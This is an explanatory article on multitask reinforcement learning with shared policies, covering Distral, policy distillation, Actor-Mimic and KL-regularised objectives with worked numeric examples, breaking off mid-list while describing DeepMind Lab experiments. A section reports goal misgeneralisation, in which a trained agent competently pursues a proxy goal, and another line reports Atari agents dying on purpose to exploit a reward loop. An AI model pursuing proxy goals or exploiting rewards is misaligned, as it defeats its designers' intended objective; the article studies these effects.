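# Multitask reinforcement learning with shared policies: transfer between tasks and the goals agents generalise

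## Background: tasks, policies and what can be shared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multitask reinforcement learning trains agents on several tasks together, so that what they learn on one task helps on the others. One way to do this is with a shared policy, a single rule of behaviour that summarises how agents act across all the tasks and pulls their behaviour on each task towards the common pattern. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), short for "distill and transfer learning", introduced a method of this kind. Two easily confused questions in this area are whether skills carry over between tasks and whether the designers' intended goal carries over with them.

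### An agent in a maze

The simplest test that Teh and colleagues ran was a grid maze with two rooms joined by a corridor and a goal on one of the squares. The state is the agent's current situation, here mainly the square it occupies. The actions are to stay put or to move one square up, down, left or right. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward. It gets −0.1 for every step, a further −0.5 for running into a wall, and +1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

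The agent aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount of 0.95, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%. An agent that starts three moves from the goal and walks straight there receives rewards of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9 (the +1 for reaching the goal minus the 0.1 penalty for the step). Its return is −0.1 + 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.95² × 0.9, or about 0.62. From ten moves away, the shortest path returns about −0.17, which is still better than the −2 for standing still for ever.

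A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation; π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the agent is three moves from the goal, a step in the right direction has an action value of 0.62. Walking into a wall first has a value of −0.6 + 0.95 × 0.62, or about −0.01, if the bump leaves the agent where it was.

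The agent starts without any of these numbers and has to estimate them by moving around. If it settles too early on the best option it has found so far, it may never discover the second room, so every method needs a way to keep the agent exploring.

In a maze this small, a table could hold the value of every action in every square. A video game has too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the gradient is the direction of adjustment that most improves performance on the latest data. Early multitask work relied heavily on the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes screen images from an Atari game as input and outputs a value for each possible action.

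### Tasks, and three ways of using several of them

A task is an environment with its own dynamics and reward function. In the notation of Teh and colleagues, all tasks have the same states and actions, but task *i* has its own probabilities p_i(s′|s,a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and its own rewards R_i(a,s). In a grid maze, for example, moving the goal changes the rewards, and shutting a door changes the dynamics. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, also let each task have its own starting positions and give the agent a label for its current task. They write the standard multitask objective for k tasks as J = (J₁ + … + J_k)/k, the average of the expected returns, so an agent can score well while failing some tasks completely.

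What counts as one task is partly a matter of convention. Teh and colleagues counted a game that draws a new map every episode as one task. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead treats each "context", meaning whatever is fixed at the start of an episode, as a separate task, so the same game would contain thousands of tasks.

Suppose the maze has eight versions, each with its goal on a different square. In multitask training, the agent, or a group of linked agents, learns all eight together and is judged on its performance on those eight. Transfer concerns a ninth version. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe the core idea as experience on one task improving learning on a related but different one, and Torrey and Shavlik, in *Transfer Learning*, also describe an improvement. Both descriptions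 count only improvement as transfer. A more useful definition is the effect, good or bad, of training on some tasks on learning or performance on others. Transfer is called negative when the effect is harmful.

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) separates transfer methods by how much practice the agent needs on a new task. Zero-shot methods need none, few-shot methods need a little, and others still train on the new task but need less data than an agent starting from scratch. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises the zero-shot case with one set of tasks for training and another for testing. The agent must maximise its return on the test tasks after training only on the training tasks, without adapting in between. In one variant, the trainer may change how often each training task comes up but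 may never use the test set.

A zero-shot test is fair only if the agent can tell what the new task is. If the agent cannot see the goal and has no label for the goal's position, the best it can do in the ninth maze is search efficiently.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Nearly every method for sharing behaviour uses two quantities from information theory. Both are easiest to see with two actions, so the example here is a square in the corridor where only left and right matter.

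Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has entropy −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69, the maximum for two actions. One that goes right nine times in ten has entropy 0.33, and one that always goes right has entropy zero. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its policy's entropy high, which stops it from settling on one action before it has tried the others.

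KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

Let p be a task policy that goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and let q be a shared policy that goes each way with probability 0.5. Then KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. It would be zero if the two policies were identical. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric. KL(p‖q) would be infinite if q gave zero probability to an action that p sometimes takes.

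When q gives every action equal probability, KL(p‖q) is the maximum entropy minus the entropy of p (0.69 − 0.33, allowing for rounding), so penalising departure from q has the same effect as rewarding entropy. The two differ once q has learned to favour some actions. Distral uses both, penalising each task policy for departing from the shared policy and rewarding it for entropy.

### What tasks can share

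Parameters are the most obvious thing to share. One network can handle all the tasks, perhaps with a small separate output section for each, and data from every task updates the shared part. Alternatively, training on a new task can start from the parameters of a network trained on earlier tasks.

Tasks can also share action probabilities. Distillation trains one policy, the student, to reproduce the action probabilities of another, the teacher. The two networks can differ in size and layout, since only their outputs have to match. Teh and colleagues argue for comparing policies rather than parameters because a single parameter in a deep network typically has no meaning of its own, unlike the probability of turning left in a given corridor.

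Finally, a teacher can generate training data by playing while its observations and actions are recorded for the student to learn from. Zhu and colleagues note that such demonstrations suit almost any learning algorithm, while distillation fits poorly with methods like DQN that never compute action probabilities explicitly. Their survey also lists value functions and models of the environment's dynamics among the things that can be transferred between tasks. In practice the categories overlap, and a single method may well use several.

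An agent that learns related tasks together should need less data for each task, or reach higher scores, because the tasks require some of the same skills. Every version of the two-room maze requires the agent to avoid walls and get through the corridor, and it seems wasteful to learn this separately for all eight versions. Atari games overlap too, since both Pong and Breakout involve hitting a moving ball with a paddle.

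Early attempts often found the opposite. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained one DQN on three Atari games at once, and it got 83.5% of the scores of three separate DQNs. In their preliminary runs with ten games, the network did no better than chance on most of them. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, trained a joint network on eight games. It did reasonably well on a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made almost no progress on Breakout or Pong. Giving each game its own upper layers hardly helped.

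Researchers usually attribute poor multitask performance to gradient interference, in which an update that helps one task harms another, and to differences in the size of rewards, which let a high-scoring game dominate training. Corrado and colleagues also point to equal practice on every task, which gives easy tasks more than they need and hard tasks too little.

### Copying finished experts into one network

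Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a separate DQN expert for each game, froze it, and recorded the screens and its action values as it played. They then trained a new network on the recordings, switching from game to game, instead of training it jointly from reward.

What exactly should the student copy? Action values are a poor target, because in many moments of an Atari game the moves have nearly the same value and the small difference is all that matters. Rusu and colleagues therefore turned the values into probabilities with a softmax, a function that exponentiates each value and rescales the results to add up to one. They divided the values by a "temperature" of 0.01 beforehand to exaggerate the differences. Two moves worth 0.62 and 0.60 would come out at about 50.5% and 49.5% without that division, and at 88% and 12% with it. The student then minimised the KL divergence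 between the teacher's probabilities and its own:

L = Σ softmax(q_T/τ) ln [softmax(q_T/τ) / softmax(q_S)]

Here q_T and q_S are the teacher's and student's outputs, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over actions and recorded moments. On Breakout, students trained this way reached 94.7% of the teacher's score. Students that copied only the teacher's top choice reached 77.6%, and those that copied the raw values reached 33.9%.

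A distilled network scored 116.9% of its teachers' level on the three games, compared with 83.5% for a jointly trained network of the same design. Nearly all of the gain over the teachers came from Q\*bert, where the distilled network scored 150%; the teachers were already close to perfect on Freeway and Pong. A network four times the size of a single expert learned all ten games and averaged 89.3%, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest.

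Part of the success doesn't depend on training on multiple tasks. Single-game students with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters also matched their teachers on average, and Rusu and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation smooths out some of the noise in what a DQN learns. The method also didn't save any data, because every expert had to finish its own training first, and the ten-game student then trained on 34,000 hours of recorded play.

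Parisotto and colleagues at the University of Toronto published Actor-Mimic the same month. It also converts the outputs of DQN experts into action probabilities and trains one network to match them, but here the student chooses the actions during training, and the experts supply the probabilities they would have assigned in the situations it reaches. A student trained only on experts' play doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. In the paper's analysis, the gap in total reward between student and expert grows linearly with the length of play when the student chooses the actions, and quadratically when the expert does.

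Parisotto and colleagues' description of the resulting network as close to expert level on seven of eight games is generous. In their table, the student's average score over the last stretch of training beat the experts' on Atlantis, Breakout and Enduro and came near on Boxing, but it was only 78% of the expert's score on Pong, 68% on Space Invaders and 59% on Crazy Climber. On Seaquest, where the expert was weak, it was 28%. Still, one network the size of a single expert played most of the eight games competently, which joint training had not achieved.

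Actor-Mimic also provided an early measurement of transfer between Atari games. Parisotto and colleagues trained a larger network on 13 games, removed its output layer, and used the rest to initialise an ordinary DQN on a game outside that set. After two million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network scored 102 and a randomly initialised network scored 5. Pong was among the 13 source games, so the pretrained network may already have learned to track a ball. Pretraining also made learning much faster on Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

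Pretraining lowered the score on Robotank, which puts the player in a tank turret in a three-dimensional scene unlike any of the source games. After ten million frames, the pretrained network scored 23 points, while one trained from a random start scored 34. Pretraining made little lasting difference on the remaining three games. In one of them, Krull, every network, pretrained or not, got stuck dying on purpose to reach a minigame that gave very large rewards for jumping around.

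In both methods, a student learns from experts that have already been trained, and the experts learn nothing from the student or each other. Distral, by Teh and colleagues, keeps the distillation step but trains the task policies and the shared policy together. The shared policy copies the task policies and also guides them, so what one task policy learns can influence the others while they are still training.

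### Skills that carry over and goals that carry over

So far, "helping on another task" has meant a higher score on that task, and a low score has meant that the skill did not transfer. But an agent can also score low when its skill transfers and it pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese in mazes whose walls changed between episodes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put it in random places, the mouse still navigated the unfamiliar mazes well, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

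The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the cheese. But throughout training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" had earned exactly the same reward, and in the new mazes the agent pursued the corner. The cheese was the intended goal and the corner was a proxy goal. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in a new situation.

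Langosco and colleagues contrast this with an agent that has merely memorised a route. If its starting square changes, it gets stuck or wanders at random because the skill itself has not carried over. Both agents earn little reward, so one has to look at where they go to tell them apart. In terms of the definition of a task, skill roughly corresponds to a grasp of the dynamics and goal to a grasp of the reward function. The distinction matters in practice because an agent without the skill can cause only accidents, while one with the skill and the wrong goal can use what it has learned to pursue an outcome its designers did not want.

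Sharing behaviour between tasks is difficult because action probabilities do not show which part of the behaviour is skill and which part is goal. In the training mazes, the same moves lead to both the cheese and the corner, so a student that reproduces them faithfully could learn to navigate very well but head for the wrong destination.

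## Building a shared policy with Distral

In Distral, the task policies shape the shared policy, which in turn guides them. Teh and colleagues derive both effects from a single objective.

Each task *i* has its own policy π_i, and all tasks share a policy π₀. The shared policy receives no task label, so in any given situation it must use one set of action probabilities for every task. This forces it to summarise the task policies. If it received the label, it could copy each task policy separately and would carry nothing from one task to another.

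### The objective

Distral maximises the following sum over tasks:

J = Σ_i E_{π_i} [ Σ_t γ^t ( R_i(a_t,s_t) − c_KL ln[π_i(a_t|s_t)/π₀(a_t|s_t)] − c_Ent ln π_i(a_t|s_t) ) ]

E_{π_i} is the average over the episodes that π_i produces in task *i*, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.95 in the maze. The constants c_KL and c_Ent, both zero or greater, set the strength of the two penalties.

The first term is the ordinary reward, and the second penalises the task policy for departing from the shared policy. The logarithm in the second term is positive for actions that the task policy takes more often than the shared policy would, and its average over the actions the task policy chooses is KL(π_i‖π₀). With c_KL = 0.1, the corridor example's divergence of 0.37 gives a penalty of 0.037 per step, about a third of the maze's penalty for taking a step.

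The third term is the entropy bonus, written as a loss. With c_Ent = 0.1, a policy that chooses evenly between two actions receives a bonus of 0.069 per step, and one that always makes the same choice receives none.

The logarithm of π_i appears in both costs, so they can share a term. Teh and colleagues define

α = c_KL/(c_KL + c_Ent) and β = 1/(c_KL + c_Ent),

and the contribution of each step becomes

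R_i(a,s) + (α/β) ln π₀(a|s) − (1/β) ln π_i(a|s).

Here α is the fraction of the total regularisation weight that keeps the task policy close to the shared one, and β sets how much reward counts relative to the two regularisation terms together. If both constants are 0.1, then α = 0.5 and β = 5. At α = 0 the shared policy has no effect, and the tasks train separately, each with an entropy bonus. At α = 1 there is no separate entropy bonus, and the only regularisation keeps each task policy close to the shared one.

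The middle term works like extra reward for actions that are common across tasks. Suppose the shared policy continues onward in the maze's corridor with probability 0.9 and turns back with probability 0.05. With c_KL = 0.1, moving onward then earns about 0.29 more than turning back (0.1 × ln(0.9/0.05)). An agent that has not yet found its goal gets this signal at every step in the corridor, while the reward itself does not yet favour either direction. Teh and colleagues expect this to help most where an agent would otherwise wander at random for a long time before reaching any reward.

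### Improving the task policies

The simplest way to maximise J is to alternate between finding the best task policies with the shared policy fixed and finding the best shared policy with the task policies fixed.

With π₀ fixed, no task's part of the sum depends on any other task's policy, so the problem splits into *n* separate ones. It is easiest to solve for a task that ends after one action. Q(a) is then just the expected reward for action *a*, and the quantity to maximise is

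Σ_a π(a) [ Q(a) + (α/β) ln π₀(a) − (1/β) ln π(a) ].

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve the α = 1 case by rearranging it into a KL divergence, and the same trick works for any α. Define a candidate policy

π*(a) = π₀(a)^α exp(βQ(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ_a π₀(a)^α exp(βQ(a)).

Taking logarithms gives βQ(a) + α ln π₀(a) = ln π*(a) + ln Z. Substituting this into the quantity above turns it into

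(1/β) [ ln Z − KL(π‖π*) ].

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best task policy and achieves the value (1/β) ln Z.

The task policy is therefore the shared policy raised to the power α, multiplied by exp(βQ) and rescaled to sum to one. Raising a policy to a power below one flattens it. With α = 0.5, a shared policy's 0.8 probability of going right becomes 0.67 before the task's own rewards have any effect. At α = 1 there is no flattening. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) rederives the α = 1 formula for a policy that maps inputs to outputs, and describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward.

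For tasks with many steps, Q must also count future rewards and future costs. The same calculation at every state gives three equations:

V_i(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a π₀(a|s)^α exp(βQ_i(s,a))

Q_i(s,a) = R_i(a,s) + γ Σ_{s′} p_i(s′|s,a) V_i(s′)

π_i(a|s) = π₀(a|s)^α exp(β[Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s)])

Estimating V and Q from experience with the first two equations is soft Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning sets V_i(s) to the value of the best action, while soft Q-learning replaces this maximum with a smoother function. In the maze, for example, a step towards the goal is worth 0.62 and a bump into the wall is worth −0.01. With α = 1 and a shared policy that chooses evenly between these two actions, V is 0.49 at β = 5, and the task policy picks the better action 96% of the time. At β = 50, V is 0.61, and as β grows further, V approaches the maximum of 0.62.

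### Refitting the shared policy

Now hold the task policies fixed. Only one term of the objective still depends on π₀:

(α/β) Σ_i E_{π_i} [ Σ_t γ^t ln π₀(a_t|s_t) ]

Apart from the constant in front, this is the log-likelihood of the task policies' actions under the shared policy, with later actions counting for less. Maximising it is a standard statistical problem, maximum-likelihood estimation, in which one chooses the probabilities that make the recorded data most likely. When π₀ is a table, the answer is to count. Pool the actions from all tasks and set π₀(a|s) to the fraction of visits to state *s* on which the agent took action *a*:

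π₀(a|s) = Σ_i d_i(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_i d_i(s)

Here d_i(s) is how often the agent visits state *s* in task *i*, with later visits again discounted. If the agent visits a square equally often in two tasks, and goes right there with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, the shared policy goes right with probability 0.5. If nine in ten of the visits come from the first task, that probability is 0.82.

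*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) describes each weight as the probability of its task given the episode so far. A shared policy with access to the whole history would behave as if someone had picked a task at random and run its policy, which is a sensible default when the task is unknown.

Rusu and colleagues used this same distillation on their Atari experts, with the KL divergence also taken from teacher to student. In Distral, the distillation follows from the objective rather than being a separate design choice, and the distilled policy is used to train the next round of task policies.

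The direction of the divergence determines which behaviours the shared policy keeps. KL(π_i‖π₀) is infinite if the shared policy gives zero probability to something a task policy does, so the best shared policy covers every behaviour that any task uses. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes it as more or less the union of the task policies. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π_i), would lead to a geometric mean, which excludes any action that even one task never takes. Using KL(π_i‖π₀) also restricts the task policies, because it heavily penalises actions that the shared policy has almost ruled out.

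The average is also over action probabilities rather than network parameters, and averaging parameters can give a different policy. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by two weights in turn, and the result is the log-odds of going right, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of right to that of left. A network with weights 2 and 1 and a network with weights −2 and −1 both produce log-odds of 2, so both go right with probability 0.881, and so does the average of their policies. Averaging their weights instead makes both weights zero, which gives a network that goes right half the time.

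Many different parameter settings give a large network the same output, since one can swap or rescale its internal units without changing what it computes. Several older methods that Teh and colleagues compare with Distral, including elastic-averaging SGD, also link a set of learners to a central one, but through their parameters rather than their policies. Teh and colleagues suggest that working with policies may be one reason Distral's training was more stable.

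### Two tasks, one of which has found a reward

Suppose there are two tasks, each a single choice between left and right. In task 1, right is worth 0.4 more than left. In task 2, the agent has found no reward yet, so it estimates the gap between them as 0. The tasks count equally, β is 5, and the shared policy starts at 50–50.

With two actions, the formula for the best task policy reduces to a sum:

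log-odds of right in task *i* = α × (log-odds in the shared policy) + β × (value gap in task *i*)

When α = 0.5 and the shared policy's log-odds start at zero, task 1's policy has log-odds of 5 × 0.4 = 2 and goes right with probability 0.881. Task 2's policy has log-odds of zero and goes right with probability 0.5. The refitted shared policy goes right with the average of these two probabilities, 0.690.

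In the second round the shared log-odds are ln(0.690/0.310) = 0.80, half of which is 0.40. This gives task 1 log-odds of 2.40 and task 2, which still has no information of its own, log-odds of 0.40. Their probabilities of going right are 0.917 and 0.599, and the shared policy's probability rises to 0.758. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with α = 1.

| Round | Task 1, α = 0.5 | Task 2, α = 0.5 | Shared, α = 0.5 | Task 1, α = 1 | Task 2, α = 1 | Shared, α = 1 |
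|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.943 | 0.690 | 0.817 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.639 | 0.784 | 0.971 | 0.817 | 0.894 |
| 4 | 0.934 | 0.656 | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.894 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.669 | 0.803 | >0.999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

With α = 0.5, the shared policy's probability of going right settles near 0.803, and the task 2 policy's settles near 0.67. The agent in task 2 therefore favours the action rewarded in task 1 but still goes left about a third of the time. This gives it a head start if its reward is also on the right, and lets it find a reward on the left soon.

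With α = 1, the policies for both tasks drift towards always going right, although the agent has never received a reward in task 2. Each round, task 2's policy becomes an exact copy of the shared policy, because nothing flattens it. Task 1's policy then moves the average a little further right, and task 2's policy follows. The probability of going left in task 2 falls by a little over 40% per round once it is small. If the agent tries one action in task 2 per round, there is about a 22% chance that it never goes left, and so never discovers any reward there, however long training lasts.

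The drift comes from the objective itself, not from alternating between the two steps. With α = 1, a task with no reward can bring its KL penalty to zero by copying the shared policy, so it adds nothing to the objective whatever the shared policy is. Only task 1's reward then matters, and the objective is highest when all the policies always go right. With α = 0.5, task 2 loses some of its entropy bonus if it copies a lopsided policy, and this loss stops the drift.

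This is why Distral adds an entropy term to a KL penalty that already discourages extreme policies. Teh and colleagues describe the general case, in which one easy task yields reward first and every policy converges on its solution, then explores too little to find the rewards in the harder tasks. A small entropy term does not help much. With α = 0.9 in the example, the policies stay slightly random, but the policy for task 2 goes left only 0.6% of the time.

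Policies can agree without making progress on their tasks. *PDM* (2026) trains two policies for a legged robot together, one that imitates a reference motion and one that performs a task, and uses KL penalties to keep the states they visit similar. When the penalties are too strong, the two policies match each other but neither completes its task.

The example also shows that the total over tasks can rise while one task does worse. Between the first round and the final balance at α = 0.5, the best achievable total rises from 0.425 to 0.450. Task 1's share rises from 0.356 to 0.391, but task 2's falls from 0.069 to 0.059 because following task 1 has made task 2's policy less varied. In the published version of their paper, Teh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between tasks can harm learning in Distral, because the shared policy constrains the task policies as well as learning from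 them.

Task 2 picks up a preference for the right that came from task 1's reward. This is hardly a skill, since there is nothing to navigate and no technique to learn. In a maze, the shared policy would pick up the habit of moving steadily through the corridor in the same way as the habit of heading for wherever most of the goals were. Which habit remains depends on the mix of tasks. If the goals are in different places, the preferences largely cancel in the average and the common movements remain. If task 2's reward had been the same size as task 1's but on the left, the shared policy would have gone back to 0.5, with the two task policies at 0.881 and 0.119.

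Task 2 causes a second problem in the early rounds, because its coin-flipping enters the average with the same weight as task 1's learned preference. The shared policy therefore partly reflects a policy that has learned nothing. *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a small decision tree where the agent goes left or right at each branch. The rewards moved between a few leaves from task to task, but the route to those leaves was always the same. After five tasks in sequence, the shared policies from Distral and similar methods still had a weaker preference between left and right at the first branch than the one from the paper's own method, which records only the preferred actions from tasks it has already trained on.

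Moskovitz and colleagues then tested a version with the KL penalty and no entropy term, delaying updates to the shared policy within each task. The existing shared policy still guided the agent during the delay. Longer delays raised the average reward at the end of training, but it dipped slightly when the delay left too little time for updates. This was a toy problem with tasks in sequence, whereas Distral trains its tasks in parallel, but the mechanism is the same as in the example.

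They also prove that a shared policy should speed up learning compared with a uniform one if it is closer, on average, to the tasks' best policies. With two actions, the uniform policy is at a distance of 0.5 from any policy that always makes the same choice. The shared policy in the example goes right with probability 0.803, so its distance is 0.197 from "always right" and 0.803 from "always left". If task 2's reward is on the right, the average distance is 0.197 and the condition holds. If the reward is on the left, the average is 0.5, the same as for the uniform policy, and the condition fails. The proof uses the reverse KL penalty, KL(π₀‖π_i), so it is only a rough guide to Distral.

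### Trust regions and the EM algorithm

With only one task and α = 1, the refitted shared policy is the previous round's task policy, so each new round penalises departure from it. In task 1 of the example, the log-odds of going right would grow by 2 every round, and the probability would rise from 0.881 to 0.982 to 0.998 and on towards certainty. Teh and colleagues equate this with trust-region methods, which prevent a policy from changing too much in one update. The best known, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), maximises expected improvement subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. Such methods limit the size of each step but not how far the policy moves over many steps, and they end in a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

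With α = 0.5, the single task's policy would stop at log-odds of 4, or a probability of 0.982. In general the limit is β/(1−α) times the value gap, and β/(1−α) equals 1/c_Ent. So in this case, for a given value gap, the final policy's randomness depends only on the entropy coefficient, and the KL coefficient affects only how quickly the policy gets there.

In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar, Teh and colleagues (2019) are more careful about comparing a KL penalty to a trust region. They point out that the penalty counts as a trust region only if it provably leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, and that their own objective has no such guarantee, even when the reference is an old copy of the policy. In Distral with several tasks, the shared policy remains a compromise between them and continues to affect the final result.

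Repeated KL penalties can also reduce the effect of random errors. After *k* rounds with one task and α = 1, the log-odds are β times the sum of *k* successive estimates of the value gap, so random errors in the estimates tend to cancel. *Leverage the Average* (2020) shows that KL regularisation implicitly averages action values and uses this to prove a strong performance bound. However, estimates that all favour the same action for a poor reason also add up. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes a similar build-up in training diffusion models, a class of generative model, where repeatedly updating the reference model can cause its tilt towards reward to accumulate.

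The alternation resembles the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard method for fitting statistical models with unobserved variables. EM alternates between estimating the unobserved variables from the current parameters and refitting the parameters to those estimates. Galashov and colleagues map each task to a data point, its reward to the log-likelihood, and the behaviour that solves it to the unobserved variable. The task policy is then the estimate for one data point, and the shared policy is the prior, the starting assumption common to all of them. As in EM, neither step can lower the objective if it is solved exactly.

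### The neural-network version

Counting actions works for a maze with a few dozen squares. In a three-dimensional game, the policies have to be neural networks, and completing each step before starting the other can be slow. Teh and colleagues therefore update all the networks together by gradient ascent on J.

They use a policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters to make an action more likely when it led to a better return than expected and less likely when it led to a worse one. Their implementation builds on A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel, and a second output of the network estimates the expected return. Distral changes what counts as reward. Each step now earns

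R_i(a,s) + (α/β) ln π₀(a|s) − (1/β) ln π_i(a|s).

In the first round of the example, task 1's best policy goes right with probability 0.881. Under this formula, going right earns 0.4 − 0.069 + 0.025 = 0.356, and going left earns 0 − 0.069 + 0.425 = 0.356. Because the totals are equal, the policy gradient doesn't shift probability between the two actions. Going left earns no reward from the environment, but its last term is 0.4 larger because the policy rarely chooses it.

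One way to set up the networks is to give each task policy its own and the shared policy another. Teh and colleagues propose an alternative that copies the form of the best task policy, the shared policy to the power α times exp(βQ). A shared network produces a score h(a|s) for each action, and a network for task *i* produces a second score f_i(a|s). The policies are

π₀(a|s) = exp(h(a|s)) / Σ_{a′} exp(h(a′|s))

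π_i(a|s) = exp(αh(a|s) + βf_i(a|s)) / Σ_{a′} exp(αh(a′|s) + βf_i(a′|s))

The Distral paper calls this a two-column architecture, with one column for the common behaviour and another for the adjustment to a particular task. At the end of the example with α = 0.5, the shared column favours right by 1.40 and task 1's column favours it by 0.4. Task 1's log-odds of going right are therefore 0.5 × 1.40 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.70, which gives the probability of 0.937 in the table. Task 2's column favours neither action, so its log-odds are 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.70, a probability of 0.67.

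The shared scores feed directly into every task policy, so anything the shared column learns changes behaviour on all tasks at once. With separate networks, each task policy benefits only after training moves it towards the shared policy. Sharing scores directly is faster, but Teh and colleagues warn that behaviour may spread before the agent has explored each task properly.

The task-specific parameters follow an ordinary policy gradient on the modified reward. The gradient for the shared column has two parts. One is the same policy gradient, summed over tasks, since changing h changes every task policy and hence every return. The other comes from the KL cost:

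(α/β) Σ_i E_{π_i} [ Σ_t γ^t Σ_a (π_i(a|s_t) − π₀(a|s_t)) ∇h(a|s_t) ]

For each action, the bracket is the difference between how often a task policy takes it and how often the shared policy would. The update raises the shared score where the shared policy falls short. In the first round of the example, task 1 contributes 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381 for going right and task 2 contributes zero. Multiplying by α/β = 0.1 gives a pull of 0.038 on the score for right and −0.038 on the score for left. The pull is zero when π₀ = (π₁ + … + π_n)/n if the tasks visit the state equally often, and otherwise when π₀ equals the visit-weighted average from the table version. Teh and colleagues call the shared policy the centroid of the task policies in this sense.

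The KL cost also determines how behaviour is divided between the shared column and the task columns. Without it, you could add any amount to the shared column's scores, h, and subtract a matching amount from every task column without changing any task policy. Nothing in training would then favour putting common behaviour in the shared column. With the KL cost, the division matters because h on its own has to summarise the task policies well.

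The full training loop runs as follows.

1. Create one shared network and one network per task, and choose c_KL and c_Ent, which fix α and β.
2. In every task, let the current task policy act for a short stretch. Teh and colleagues used 32 parallel workers per task and batches of 20 steps.
3. For each step, compute the action probabilities under both the task policy and the shared policy, and use them to turn the environment's reward into the modified reward.
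4. Add up the discounted modified rewards from each step onward, with an estimate of the value of whatever follows the stretch. Subtract the return the agent expected at that step.
5. Update each task's network with the policy gradient, so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more likely, and correct the estimates of expected return.
6. Update the shared network with the policy gradients from all tasks plus the term that pulls it towards the centroid. If the task policies have entirely separate networks, only the centroid term applies.
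7. Return to step 2 with the new policies.

The table version for the two-room maze replaces steps 3 to 6 with the alternation between a round of soft Q-learning on ten steps of experience for each task and a recount of the pooled actions. Teh and colleagues ran it with β = 5 and no entropy term, the setting that gradually leads to certainty in the example. But they added one imaginary observation of every action in every square before counting, so the shared policy could never give an action zero probability. This offers some of the protection that the entropy term provides in the larger experiments.

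With the second column, Distral's networks need at most twice as much computation as A3C's. Teh and colleagues report only slightly longer running times, because simulating the environments takes up much of the time with either method. Distral's end product is a set of policies, each specialised for its own task, and the shared policy is mainly a means of training them. Guided policy search, an earlier method for single tasks, instead optimises individual trajectories to train one central policy, which is its end product.

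## Setting the strength, network layout and inputs of the shared policy

Anyone who trains with Distral must choose how strongly to pull the task policies toward the shared policy, whether the task policies use the shared network's scores directly, and what information the shared policy receives. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2017 to 2022 and comes from simulated mazes and robot bodies, with networks that are very small by 2026 standards. The performance results are out of date, but the comparisons between settings still explain a lot about when a shared policy helps.

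### The two-room maze

Teh and colleagues gave each task in the two-room maze its own randomly chosen goal and started every episode from a random square. They compared Distral, using only the KL penalty, with soft Q-learning that trained a separate policy for each task. Distral learned clearly faster, reached better policies and was more stable during training. The researchers did not tune the settings and report that the results are not sensitive to them.

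The shared policy received the agent's position, previous action and previous reward. In the corridor, it learned to keep the agent moving in the same direction. It could not have learned this from the position alone, because trips to the left and right would have cancelled out in the average.

This habit makes exploration much faster. In a closed corridor ten moves long, an agent that chooses left or right at random needs 100 moves on average to get from one end to the other. If it keeps its direction nine times in ten, it needs 20. However, all the tasks had the same walls, which makes sharing a policy about as easy as it can be.

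### Seven algorithms in DeepMind Lab

For harder tests, Teh and colleagues used DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment that the agent views in the first person as small colour images. The agent never sees the whole map, so its network includes a memory. They used three sets of tasks, listed here from the most alike to the most varied:

- Eight mazes, each with its own fixed layout, where the agent collects rewards and repeatedly finds a goal object from different starting points.
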